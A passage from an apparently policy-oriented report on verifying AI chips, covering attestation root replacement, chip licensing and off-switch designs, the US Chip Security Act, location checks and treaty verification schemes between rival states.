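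A root has no issuer above it that could revoke it, so each verifier has to delete its stored copy, usually through a software update. Any verifier that misses the update will keep accepting forgeries. Removing NVIDIA's root would also make every NVIDIA GPU fail attestation until the company set up a new one. If the maker itself is dishonest, a new root would leave the same company in charge.

Web certificate authorities have practice replacing roots that haven't failed. Cloudflare's *DigiCert Legacy Root (G1) distrust by major browsers* describes a retirement that DigiCert announced in 2023 and browsers were to complete on April 15, 2026. By then, DigiCert had been issuing certificates from the successor root for more than five years. Mozilla's policy, *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, is to stop trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Intel's SGX root, created in 2018,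 has a lifespan about twice that long.

Intel may have to replace it much sooner because the SGX chain uses a signature method called ECDSA P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that from March 15, 2027, Chrome intends to stop trusting any web certificate authority whose key uses P-256. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms, and urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. Chrome's deadline doesn't apply to chips. But if P-256 signatures became forgeable, revoking individual keys would be useless, since an attacker could forge Intel's root signature too. Intel would need new certificates, a new root in every verifier and a new method for signing attestations.

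## Keeping legitimate owners from being locked out

When a certifier's key leaks or a root has to be removed, owners of good chips can lose their endorsements through no fault of their own. This can also happen without an attack.

| Cause | How it shuts out an honest owner | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier revoked | Verifiers refuse all its endorsements, including the true ones | A second endorsement already in place |
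| Certifier offline | An endorsement runs out before the owner can renew it | A longer validity period or a grace period |
| Certifier hostile | It refuses for commercial or political reasons | Appeal to another certifier |
| Certifier too dear | A small owner can't afford the inspection | Cheaper checks or more competition |
| Trust anchor expires | The chip's certificates no longer lead to an accepted root | An overlap between old and new roots, or spare keys |
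| Hardware too old | The chip can't produce the evidence that verifiers now want | Another kind of evidence, such as an inspection |
| List of certifiers closed | Nobody who would serve the owner can join | Published admission criteria |

A remedy for one cause of lockout may do little for another. For example, a longer-lasting endorsement prevents a lockout during a power cut at the certifier, but only delays one if a hostile certifier refuses renewal.

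### What a failed check sets off

The harm from a lock-out depends on what happens after a failed check. In the mildest case, a regulator receives a report and the chip keeps working. In confidential computing, the customer withholds its data or model, so the chip can still run, but not for that customer. In the most severe designs, the chip stops working.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight, and 50 of the GPUs wrongly fail a check. If a failure leads only to a report, the operator has 50 cases to explain. If customers rent whole servers and refuse any with a failed GPU, up to 400 GPUs stand idle. If every chip needs a current licence to run and the licensing body goes offline for too long, all 10,000 stop. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour for each GPU, the operator would then lose $720,000 a day.

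In 2024, James Petrie worked out an early design for such licences, which he called offline licensing. A regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the chip's firmware checks the signature before allowing work to continue. The owner can deliver the licence as a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The chip must run only firmware signed by its maker, block any return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have protected memory to keep track of licences. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has all three features, so a firmware update might be enough to add licensing to existing chips. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access could still defeat the check, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be expensive.

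*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses that weakness with new hardware. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block generates its own nonce and blocks part of the chip's work until it receives a validly signed licence that includes the nonce, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable many blocks scattered among the circuits that do the useful work.

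Building the license check into thousands of circuits would hinder smugglers, but also honest owners whose licensing body has failed. If the check is in firmware, the chip maker could probably issue an update that removes it. If it is in the circuits and the licensing body loses its private key, the chips will stop working permanently unless the designers provided a spare key.

### How long a licence should last

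A longer licence protects the owner against outages and gives a diverted chip more time to run. Let L be the length of a licence and R the interval between renewals, both in days. Just before a renewal, the licence has L−R days left. It is therefore certain to survive an outage of length D only if

$$D \le L - R$$

A 90-day licence that the owner renews every 10 days will survive an 80-day outage. If the owner renews every 30 days, the licence may last only 60 days into the outage. Renewing more often therefore protects the honest owner without lengthening the licence.

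But a smuggler who diverts the chip just after a renewal can run it for 90 days, even if the regulator learns of the diversion immediately and refuses the next licence. If the regulator takes T days to find out and keeps renewing the licence until then, the chip can run for up to T + 90 days.

| Licence, renewed every 10 days | Longest outage it is sure to survive | Longest run after a known diversion |
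|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 80 days | 90 days |
| 365 days | 355 days | 365 days |

If diversions happen at random times between renewals, a diverted chip with a 90-day licence has 85 days left on average. Smugglers who diverted 1,000 chips a month would have about 2,800 running at any time, compared with about 800 if licences lasted 30 days. These figures assume that the regulator notices every diversion immediately and that nobody defeats the licence check.

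A grace period lets a chip keep running for some days after its licence expires. If it applies automatically, it has the same effect as a longer licence, because a smuggler gets the same extra days as the owner. It weakens security less if it starts only when a second body confirms that the licensing body is down. A smuggler would then benefit only during a real outage, though he would have a reason to cause one. The licence could also allow less computing during the grace period, for example enough to finish and save current work but not to start a large training run.

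All of this assumes that the chip has the correct date. A chip that has been offline for months may have no trustworthy clock, and an owner could set an ordinary clock back. The chip can instead count the work it has done, so that a licence runs out after a set amount of use. The licence then doesn't run out while an owner's machine is in storage, but a smuggler could also save the allowance for later.

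### Second certifiers and spare keys

An owner can prepare for the loss of a certifier by getting endorsements from two at once. If verifiers always accept either endorsement, a cheat gets two chances to have a false claim endorsed. At the illustrative rates used earlier (2 percent for endorsing a false claim and 5 percent for refusing a true one), lock-out falls from 5 to 0.25 percent, while false acceptance rises from 2 to about 4 percent. A scheme can avoid most of that increase by treating the second endorsement as a standby that counts only after someone has suspended the first certifier or confirmed an outage. The owner still has to pay for both endorsements, and the second certifier must check the claim independently.

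Only refused owners need an appeal, so appeals are few enough to justify a more thorough check than the first certifier's. If the appeal body made the same sort of check, the error rates would be those of accepting either endorsement. Suppose instead that an inspector visits the site and endorses only 0.2 percent of false claims, but still refuses 5 percent of true ones. False acceptance then rises from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, and lock-out falls to 0.25 percent as before. Out of 10,000 legitimate chips, 500 would go to appeal and about 25 would remain locked out. These figures assume that the first result doesn't influence the inspector.

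Neither remedy helps if a chip accepts licences under only one key and that key is lost. Makers could install the public keys of several licensing authorities at manufacture and keep the spare private keys in separate vaults. But each spare is another key that could be stolen. If each key has a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen during the chip's life, the chance that a thief gets at least one of three is about 1.5 percent. The chip could instead require two of the spares to sign before it accepts a replacement for the main key, so that one stolen spare would be useless on its own.

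Spare keys should also use a different signature method from the main key, in case somebody learns to forge the main key's signatures. The drawback is that the chip needs tested code for a method it may never use.

High fees are harder to fix without weakening the check. On the web, Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015 because a computer can confirm that an applicant controls a website. No equally cheap automatic test can show who holds a GPU. A scheme could subsidise inspections for small owners or let them share an inspector, but if it only caps the fee, certifiers may spend less time on each site.

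A closed list of certifiers needs published criteria, a deadline for decisions and reasons for each refusal. If a country has no listed certifier, an owner could then find or set up one that qualifies. A hostile applicant can also use the published criteria to prepare, so the checks on track record and ultimate ownership described earlier remain necessary.

### What happened when trust anchors changed

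The internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, has already changed a trust anchor stored on machines all over the world. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS answers, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. Internet providers and others run programs called resolvers that look up names for their users. Resolvers that check these signatures keep a copy of the root's public key. If a resolver has only the old key after a change, it rejects the answers it gets, and its users can't reach most of the internet by name.

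ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, published a new root key in July 2017 and planned to start using it that October. Resolvers with automatic updating would accept the new key after seeing it signed with the old one for 30 days. That delay gives people time to notice if someone who has stolen the old key tries to introduce another. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they held, and in September around 5 percent of those reporting had only the old one. ICANN postponed the change by a year and tried to reach the operators of those resolvers.

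The change on October 11, 2018, went smoothly for nearly everyone. The best-known exception was the Irish provider Eir, where some customers lost service for several hours. For the second change, planned for October 11, 2026, ICANN put the new key into the system 21 months in advance.

The postponement did little harm because nobody had stolen the old key. It also depended on measurements that chip attestation lacks. There is no public count of how many verifiers store a particular NVIDIA or Intel root, so either company would have to guess how many customers a change would lock out.

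Expiring certificates created a different problem for personal computers. Secure Boot is a firmware check that allows only approved software to run when a computer starts. Most Windows computers relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, two of which expired in June 2026 and a third in October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023. A computer without the replacements would still start, because firmware generally doesn't enforce expiry dates, and it would still install ordinary Windows updates. However, it could no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including blocks on start-up software later found to be unsafe.

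Microsoft's approach avoided a mass lock-out by leaving some machines less secure. It can also leave owners dependent on a company that no longer supports their old hardware. The firmware accepts one of the new certificates through the normal update process only if the computer's manufacturer has signed it. If that manufacturer has closed or lost its key, the owner may have to install the certificate by hand, which may not be possible on some models.

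When Intel closed its first SGX attestation service on April 2, 2025, some owners lost the ability to attest. The service used an anonymous signature method called EPID, and only Intel could check the results. Intel directed users to a newer system, in which customers can run their own verifier, but many older processors lack a hardware feature that it requires. These processors still work as computers, but they can't prove to a remote party that a program is running inside SGX. A long overlap between the two systems helped owners who could buy or rent newer machines. For the others, the only remedies would have been to keep the old service open or to accept another kind of evidence.

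This problem could occur on a larger scale under export controls and treaties, because a chip may change hands several times and remain useful after its maker stops supporting it. Accepting periodic physical inspections for old chips would keep their owners in the scheme. But if inspections were easier to cheat than attestation, people who wanted to cheat would seek out old chips.

### The US Chip Security Act

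The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on May 15, 2025, would turn several of these choices into law. It would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them to China or another country of concern. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on March 26, 2026. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

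In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the committee's one-year deadline but softened other parts. The marked-up text in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that the original deadline was 180 days. Rehman quotes the main passages of the March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

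| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Extent of the duty | Location verification before export | Reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" | Reliable verification, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Reports to the government | Required for credible signs of diversion or tampering | Required when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is in order | The department may require them |
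| Stronger mechanisms later | The department must require those it finds appropriate | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would first study the possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. The rules could vary by region and company, according to the risk of diversion, and would not apply to chips inside the United States.

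#### Who may vouch for an inventory

The June text allows several kinds of mechanism. Auditors can visit the approved site, or a trusted server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. An organisation can also periodically attest that all the chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department can approve other methods if they show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip.

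The July 2025 draft allowed only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries to vouch for an inventory. Huizenga's version adds any other body the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable. A US company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including when they are repaired or thrown away. The text doesn't specify whether the same condition applies to the other bodies, and it gives no criteria for judging their reliability.

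So a data-centre company in Malaysia or France could become its own certifier only at the Secretary's discretion. If the Secretary refused, the company might still qualify through audits or signal checks, but it would have little chance of overturning the refusal, because the amendment applies a section of US export law that exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Publishing criteria for approval in the final rule would remove much of this uncertainty.

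The amendment also excludes ordinary server processors, so Intel's ownership endorsements and similar schemes wouldn't be enough to meet its requirements.

#### Time for repairs

A broken cable or a faulty update can prevent a mechanism from confirming a chip's location. Both the March and June versions require the department to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Neither sets a number of days, so the final rule would have to.

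Choosing how long to allow for repairs is like setting a grace period. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or a little over 600 a day (Tavenner, 2026). If smuggling continued at that rate and the rule allowed 30 days for repairs, about 18,000 diverted chips could be within their repair period at any time. Commerce could allow less time when there are signs of tampering, or when many chips fail together at one site but others on the same network do not.

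Because the consequence is a report and not a shutdown, a generous repair period matters less to owners here than it would under a licensing system. A report could still harm them if it led to an investigation or the loss of future export licences.

#### The waiver

The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security. A waiver would also be allowed only if the government's other export powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips that escape the rules. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis, compared with seven days in the July 2025 draft.

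This would help US chip makers if foreign customers switched to Chinese products. It isn't designed for a single owner whose chips wrongly fail a check, since one owner's trouble would hardly show that national competitiveness is burdened. Neither the March passages that Rehman quotes nor the June text sets up an appeal for such an owner.

#### Kill switches

Many foreign buyers worry that tracking will lead to remote control. The amendment says it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The amendment also doesn't direct the Secretary to require hardware changes for location checks.

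The clause is weaker than a ban on kill switches. It prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to install them, but another clause preserves the Secretary's existing powers under export law. The Secretary may also require stronger mechanisms later, after a study that covers ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. The bill as introduced went further and included a study of how to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June version omits that study.

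#### The defence bill in December 2026

By mid-July, Senate leaders intended to put the Act into their version of the defence bill, according to a news report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). It was in the Senate version by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill. The Act had changed little, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

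As of December 5, the Act was not yet law. Congress had not released the final wording, so details of the June version could still change. Both chambers also had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

### The argument over location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act shortly before the committee vote. SIA (2026) called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. Other trade groups have pointed out that some data centres have unreliable internet connections or none.

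Supporters answer that the technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, points to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100 and to NVIDIA's statement that software for checking location is technically feasible. It also objects that no one can test the technology at global scale, as the industry demands, without first being allowed to deploy it. It notes that the Act allows on-site audits for facilities without a connection.

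Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor and former physicist, has said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm his account to reporters. The company has since moved partway toward his position. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Eastland adds that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

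Tracking honest customers' chips now looks feasible, but NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show whether customers who interfere with the software can be caught. CSET researchers judged five groups of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and signal checks met all four criteria. Inventory tools were among those that fell short on security, so Commerce has reason to be careful about attestations that rest on an owner's own records. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks.

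Signal checks rely on the limited speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip:

$$d \le 100\ \text{km} \times t_{\text{ms}}$$

If a chip answers a server in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. If the nearest forbidden country is 1,500 kilometres from the server, the response time proves that the chip is outside that country. But if congestion adds another 10 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,000 kilometres away, and the check can no longer rule out diversion, even though the chip hasn't moved.

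Delays can make an honest chip fail the location check, but they can't make a distant chip seem closer. Operators can reduce these failures by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest answer, or by using more servers. The check can still wrongly accept a chip, because it locates whatever device holds the chip's key. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small computer in the approved country to answer the signals while the chip worked elsewhere.

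Some of the opposition is more commercial than technical. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify locations themselves, but argues that a government mandate would make American chips look as though Washington controlled them. Industry executives told reporters that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also mentions possible compliance costs for NVIDIA.

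In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman cites as a precedent his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. The comparison is a fair warning about how buyers might react, although those rules restricted sales far more than a location check would. The Act could also benefit exporters, because it requires Commerce to consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls.

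Rehman, who has no legal background, argues instead that the Act is too slow and too lenient. It calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, so an owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the visit. The one-year deadline could delay the first mechanisms until December 2027, and stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also wants the department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which the Act permits but doesn't require. Random inspections would be an improvement and would place little burden on honest owners. A compulsory register would help investigators spot duplicates and missing chips, but owners would need a way to correct mistakes, since a wrong entry could make a legitimate chip look smuggled.

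Foster wants a stricter system. His first plan, which Reuters described in May 2025, would have stopped chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act has no such provision and would only reveal where chips are. Infobae reports that he intends to introduce another bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. An outage at the licensing body could then stop a lawful owner's chips, so the bill would have to specify how long a licence lasts and who can issue one when the usual body can't.

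## Certifiers that rival states could accept

Under the Chip Security Act, a US cabinet secretary would decide whose certifications to accept. That may be enough for American exports, but China would be very unlikely to accept it in an agreement limiting AI development in both countries. An American chip maker could certify chips that don't exist, and Chinese officials would have no way to tell. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese maker, and the US already refuses to recognise some test laboratories just because the Chinese state owns part of them. So no chip maker's root key can serve as a trust anchor for both sides.

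On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip sold to Chinese customers. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It demanded supporting documents, but documents cannot prove that a chip has no backdoor.

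NVIDIA denies that its chips contain backdoors. It later demonstrated optional software for checking a chip's location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes Chinese concern that such features could let the US into secure systems, so a check that reassures the US government can alarm the Chinese government. The US has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sells only small numbers there because the Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases. Fear of backdoors may be one reason, though a wish to favour Chinese chip makers would also explain the delay.

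Researchers have proposed three ways around the problem. The two states could design a device together, inspect each other's chips closely enough to trust them, or arrange the checks so that neither has to trust the other's chips.

### A jointly designed device

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the trusted functions in a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about it or block it. It could confirm, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

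If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets inside, including the signing key, and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. But if the guarantee processor also enforces rules, it blocks the AI chip unless the owner regularly installs approved updates, perhaps every three months. That would bring back China's worry about remote shutdown. A version that only verifies claims would avoid this.

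The whole design would be open source, but experts can still miss a subtle weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. It suggests that engineers from rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because mathematical proof helps much less with physical defences than with software.

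States that couldn't work together might use two guarantee processors, one from each side. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could trust the device if the two sides didn't collude. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, or put one side's enclosure inside the other's. Either side might also be able to lock its rival's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

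Inspectors would then have to confirm that factories built what the engineers designed. Each side would keep staff at the factories, and independent laboratories would test the processors. Customers would receive randomly assigned devices, so a cheat couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

Inspectors would also examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If they had altered ten, the chance would be 1 percent. In either case, the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling at this rate could deter a state that needed thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model, but it would do little against someone trying to steal a model, who might need only one compromised device.

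### Inspecting a rival's chips

A state could inspect chips designed by its rival instead of designing a new device. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work. The designer discloses the design of the chip's security features. Inspectors pick finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They compare the scans with the disclosed design and must also search that design for backdoors. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, but inspectors can save time by stripping several copies to different depths in parallel and scanning only the security circuits.

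The inspection destroys the chip. If 1 percent of chips were altered, inspectors would need a sample of 299, as in the earlier re-inspection example. At about $30,000 per H100, that would cost roughly $9 million, which is affordable for a treaty. But Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Inspectors learn most about the chips they have destroyed, and even if they find no altered chips in the sample, a few could remain among the chips still in use.

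Watching the chips being made would give better evidence, but Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from companies such as NVIDIA and its manufacturer TSMC, and from their governments, because inspectors might learn trade secrets. Older, simpler chips are easier to check. They are too slow to train leading AI models but could run a separate monitoring device.

A chip's designer normally signs its firmware, so the designer could replace good firmware with a malicious update even after a perfect inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing key and giving the power to approve firmware to the state doing the checking. The chip's owner would then have to trust that state instead.

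Shared control could help in two ways. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a few of the owner's chips issue operating licences while the other state monitors all communication with those chips, so that it sees every licence but cannot refuse any. Harack and colleagues propose locking a newly trained model with two keys, one from each state. The model would stay locked until a jointly secured data centre had checked it, after which the other state would release its key. This gives the owner a strong reason to cooperate, but it also gives the other state leverage. If the agreement collapsed before then, the owner might lose a model that was very expensive to train.

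### Separate devices that must agree

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* advises against trying to make AI chips that rivals can both trust. It cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the paper in 2026 as a draft for others to criticise.

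In Cankaya's design, each side runs its own computers on the same data. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that route the data and contain no computer logic. These include optical splitters, which copy a light signal through fused glass fibres, and data diodes, which let signals travel in only one direction.

Suppose the data centre is in China and the US wants to check what runs there:

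1. An American device, called a network tap, copies the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world. It computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting it. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could conceal stolen data.
2. A splitter gives China a copy of everything the tap sends out. China recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and would notice anything extra.
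3. A Chinese relay converts the light signal to electricity and back, then forwards the hashes in batches or at random times. This removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the American device, which checks that the relay changed nothing.
4. Both states store the hashes, but only China keeps the original data. Later, the US picks some hashes at random and sends its choices through a one-way link to a sealed audit room inside the data centre.
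5. China must supply the data behind those hashes. Splitters feed identical copies to at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by China, one by the US and one by a third party.
6. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI computation and compares the answer with the recorded one. It then applies the agreed rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list.
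7. The sets compare their verdicts. If all agree, a short result leaves the room through another relay and set of splitters, so both states see the same thing.

If China can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false claim or a technical problem, so the two states investigate. If the computers' answers differ from one another, nothing leaves the room and an investigation follows.

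Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which nobody can fully trust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer sends a fast chip the inputs but not the expected answer, so the chip can't simply copy it. The rerun must also match the original exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for a small model, but the software isn't yet efficient.

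### How a deliberate fault leaks information

The requirement for agreement protects China's secrets by letting its computers block any result that reveals too much, but a missing result also reveals information. The American computers in the audit room handle secret Chinese data, and someone could have programmed them to give the wrong verdict when a certain secret bit is 1 and the correct verdict when it is 0. The US would then learn the bit from whether a result came out.

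Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per event. The proposed remedy is a fault budget, which is a rate of faults that both states agree to tolerate before they suspect foul play. The budget needs to take account of which audits fail as well as how many. If there are N audits and at most B faults, the number of bits that the pattern of failures can carry is at most

$$\log_2 \sum_{i=0}^{B}\binom{N}{i}$$

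With no limit on faults, 1,000 audits could leak 1,000 bits. A limit of five faults reduces this to about 43 bits, which is still far more than five, because the choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. The computers could exploit this only if they stored secrets from one audit to the next, so wiping their memory would help. The states could also release results in ten batches of 100 and delay any batch that contains a fault. This would lower the maximum leak to about 9 bits, but one innocent error would delay 100 results. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits from the audit room could matter.

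A tight budget would also produce false accusations. If honest equipment averaged two random faults per 1,000 audits, it would exceed a budget of five faults in about one of every 60 sets of 1,000 audits. Raising the budget to ten would nearly eliminate false accusations but let a dishonest device leak about 78 bits. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has run such a system long enough to measure its faults.

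### Voting with three states

If the United States, China and a third state shared control of a system of flexHEGs, they would have to decide how many signatures are needed to change the rules on everyone's chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows different thresholds for different kinds of update.

If all three states must sign, none of them can have a rule forced on it, but each can block the others. The state most willing to take risks then effectively decides how strict the rules are. Blocking is particularly dangerous after one state finds a way around the rules, because that state could refuse to sign the fix and keep breaking the rules while the other two remained bound by them.

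If two of three signatures are enough, any two states can overrule the other. The US and the third state could slow down a type of chip used mainly in China, or China and the third state could do the same to an American one. The US and China would therefore compete for the third state's support, and neither would feel safe.

Giving the large states more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose the US and China have two votes each, the third state has one, and a change needs four. Neither large state can be outvoted, but the third state's vote never affects the result. No set of weights can give both large states a veto and the third state influence short of a veto, because if every change needs both large states, either their votes are enough or the third state's is also required.

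The states also have to decide what happens when they can't agree on an update before the old one expires. The chips would all lock unless the states could extend the current rules, and each threshold for doing so has its own danger:

| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | A state agrees to stricter rules but secretly extends the old ones for some of its own chips |
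| 2 of 3 | Two states refuse to extend until the third meets their demands |
| All 3 | Any state can shut down the whole system alone |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours unanimity for new rules and something like a majority for extensions. It also suggests letting chips with expired rules fall back on a basic set that still allows small computations and approved models. This would make threats to block an extension less harmful, but the fallback would be hard to build into early devices.

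With separate devices, as in Cankaya's design, no state can change another's verdict. But if the American device finds a forbidden model in the Chinese data centre while the Chinese and third-state devices find nothing wrong, Cankaya's rule gives no result. A majority vote would clear China, but the US would have to trust two foreign devices over its own.

The third state's device may not be independent either. Cankaya treats any processor as untrusted unless the state relying on it made it domestically. Few states could do that, and one that bought its processors from China or the US might give its supplier a second vote. A state that suspects both of the other certifiers can't rely on the earlier result, which shows only that three certifiers can tolerate one liar.

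Somebody therefore has to settle disputes outside the technical system. The states could first repeat the audit on replacement hardware to rule out a technical fault. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a pause of the computers involved and finally partial penalties. Each step requires a political decision.

Separate verdicts do let a state respond quickly if it believes that another is cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that this may make an agreement more stable than rules locked into the chips, because the victim wouldn't first have to free its own chips. It uses a simple model of two states in which neither gains by cheating first as long as

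$$V(1-c)\,w < 1$$

V is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both states, and w is the chance that whoever cheats first wins. If V is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74 percent. Raising V to 2 lowers the limit to 56 percent. Fast detection helps by keeping w close to one half. These values are guesses, and a third state that could change sides would complicate the calculation.

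### What nuclear arms control learned

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when trying to confirm that an object is a real warhead, because its owner can't show them detailed radiation measurements without revealing secrets. Engineers built information barriers, which take the measurements and show inspectors only a simple result. One system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

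According to Cankaya, three decades of such work produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple custom chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. This is discouraging for flexHEGs because a guarantee processor has to run general-purpose software and accept updates, while a warhead detector can do one fixed calculation. The outlook is worse for inspecting whole AI chips, which are even more complex. Cankaya's design avoids the need for a shared processor, but its audit computers must run complicated programs on secret data, which a warhead detector never had to do.

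Other parts of the nuclear record are more encouraging. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on verification during the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 depended on equipment that let the US confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet factory were permitted. Harack and colleagues note that engineers began developing this equipment years before the two countries signed. They also propose publishing the designs for AI verification devices and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that far more people would examine the designs than if only a few government teams did.

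### Cost, time and guards

| | Jointly designed device | Inspected AI chips | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both states must trust | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | The chip's security features and the control of its keys | Optical parts, wiring and physical security |
| Cost | Developers might accept 5% of data-centre cost to satisfy regulations | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s if their security proved inadequate | Goal of under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
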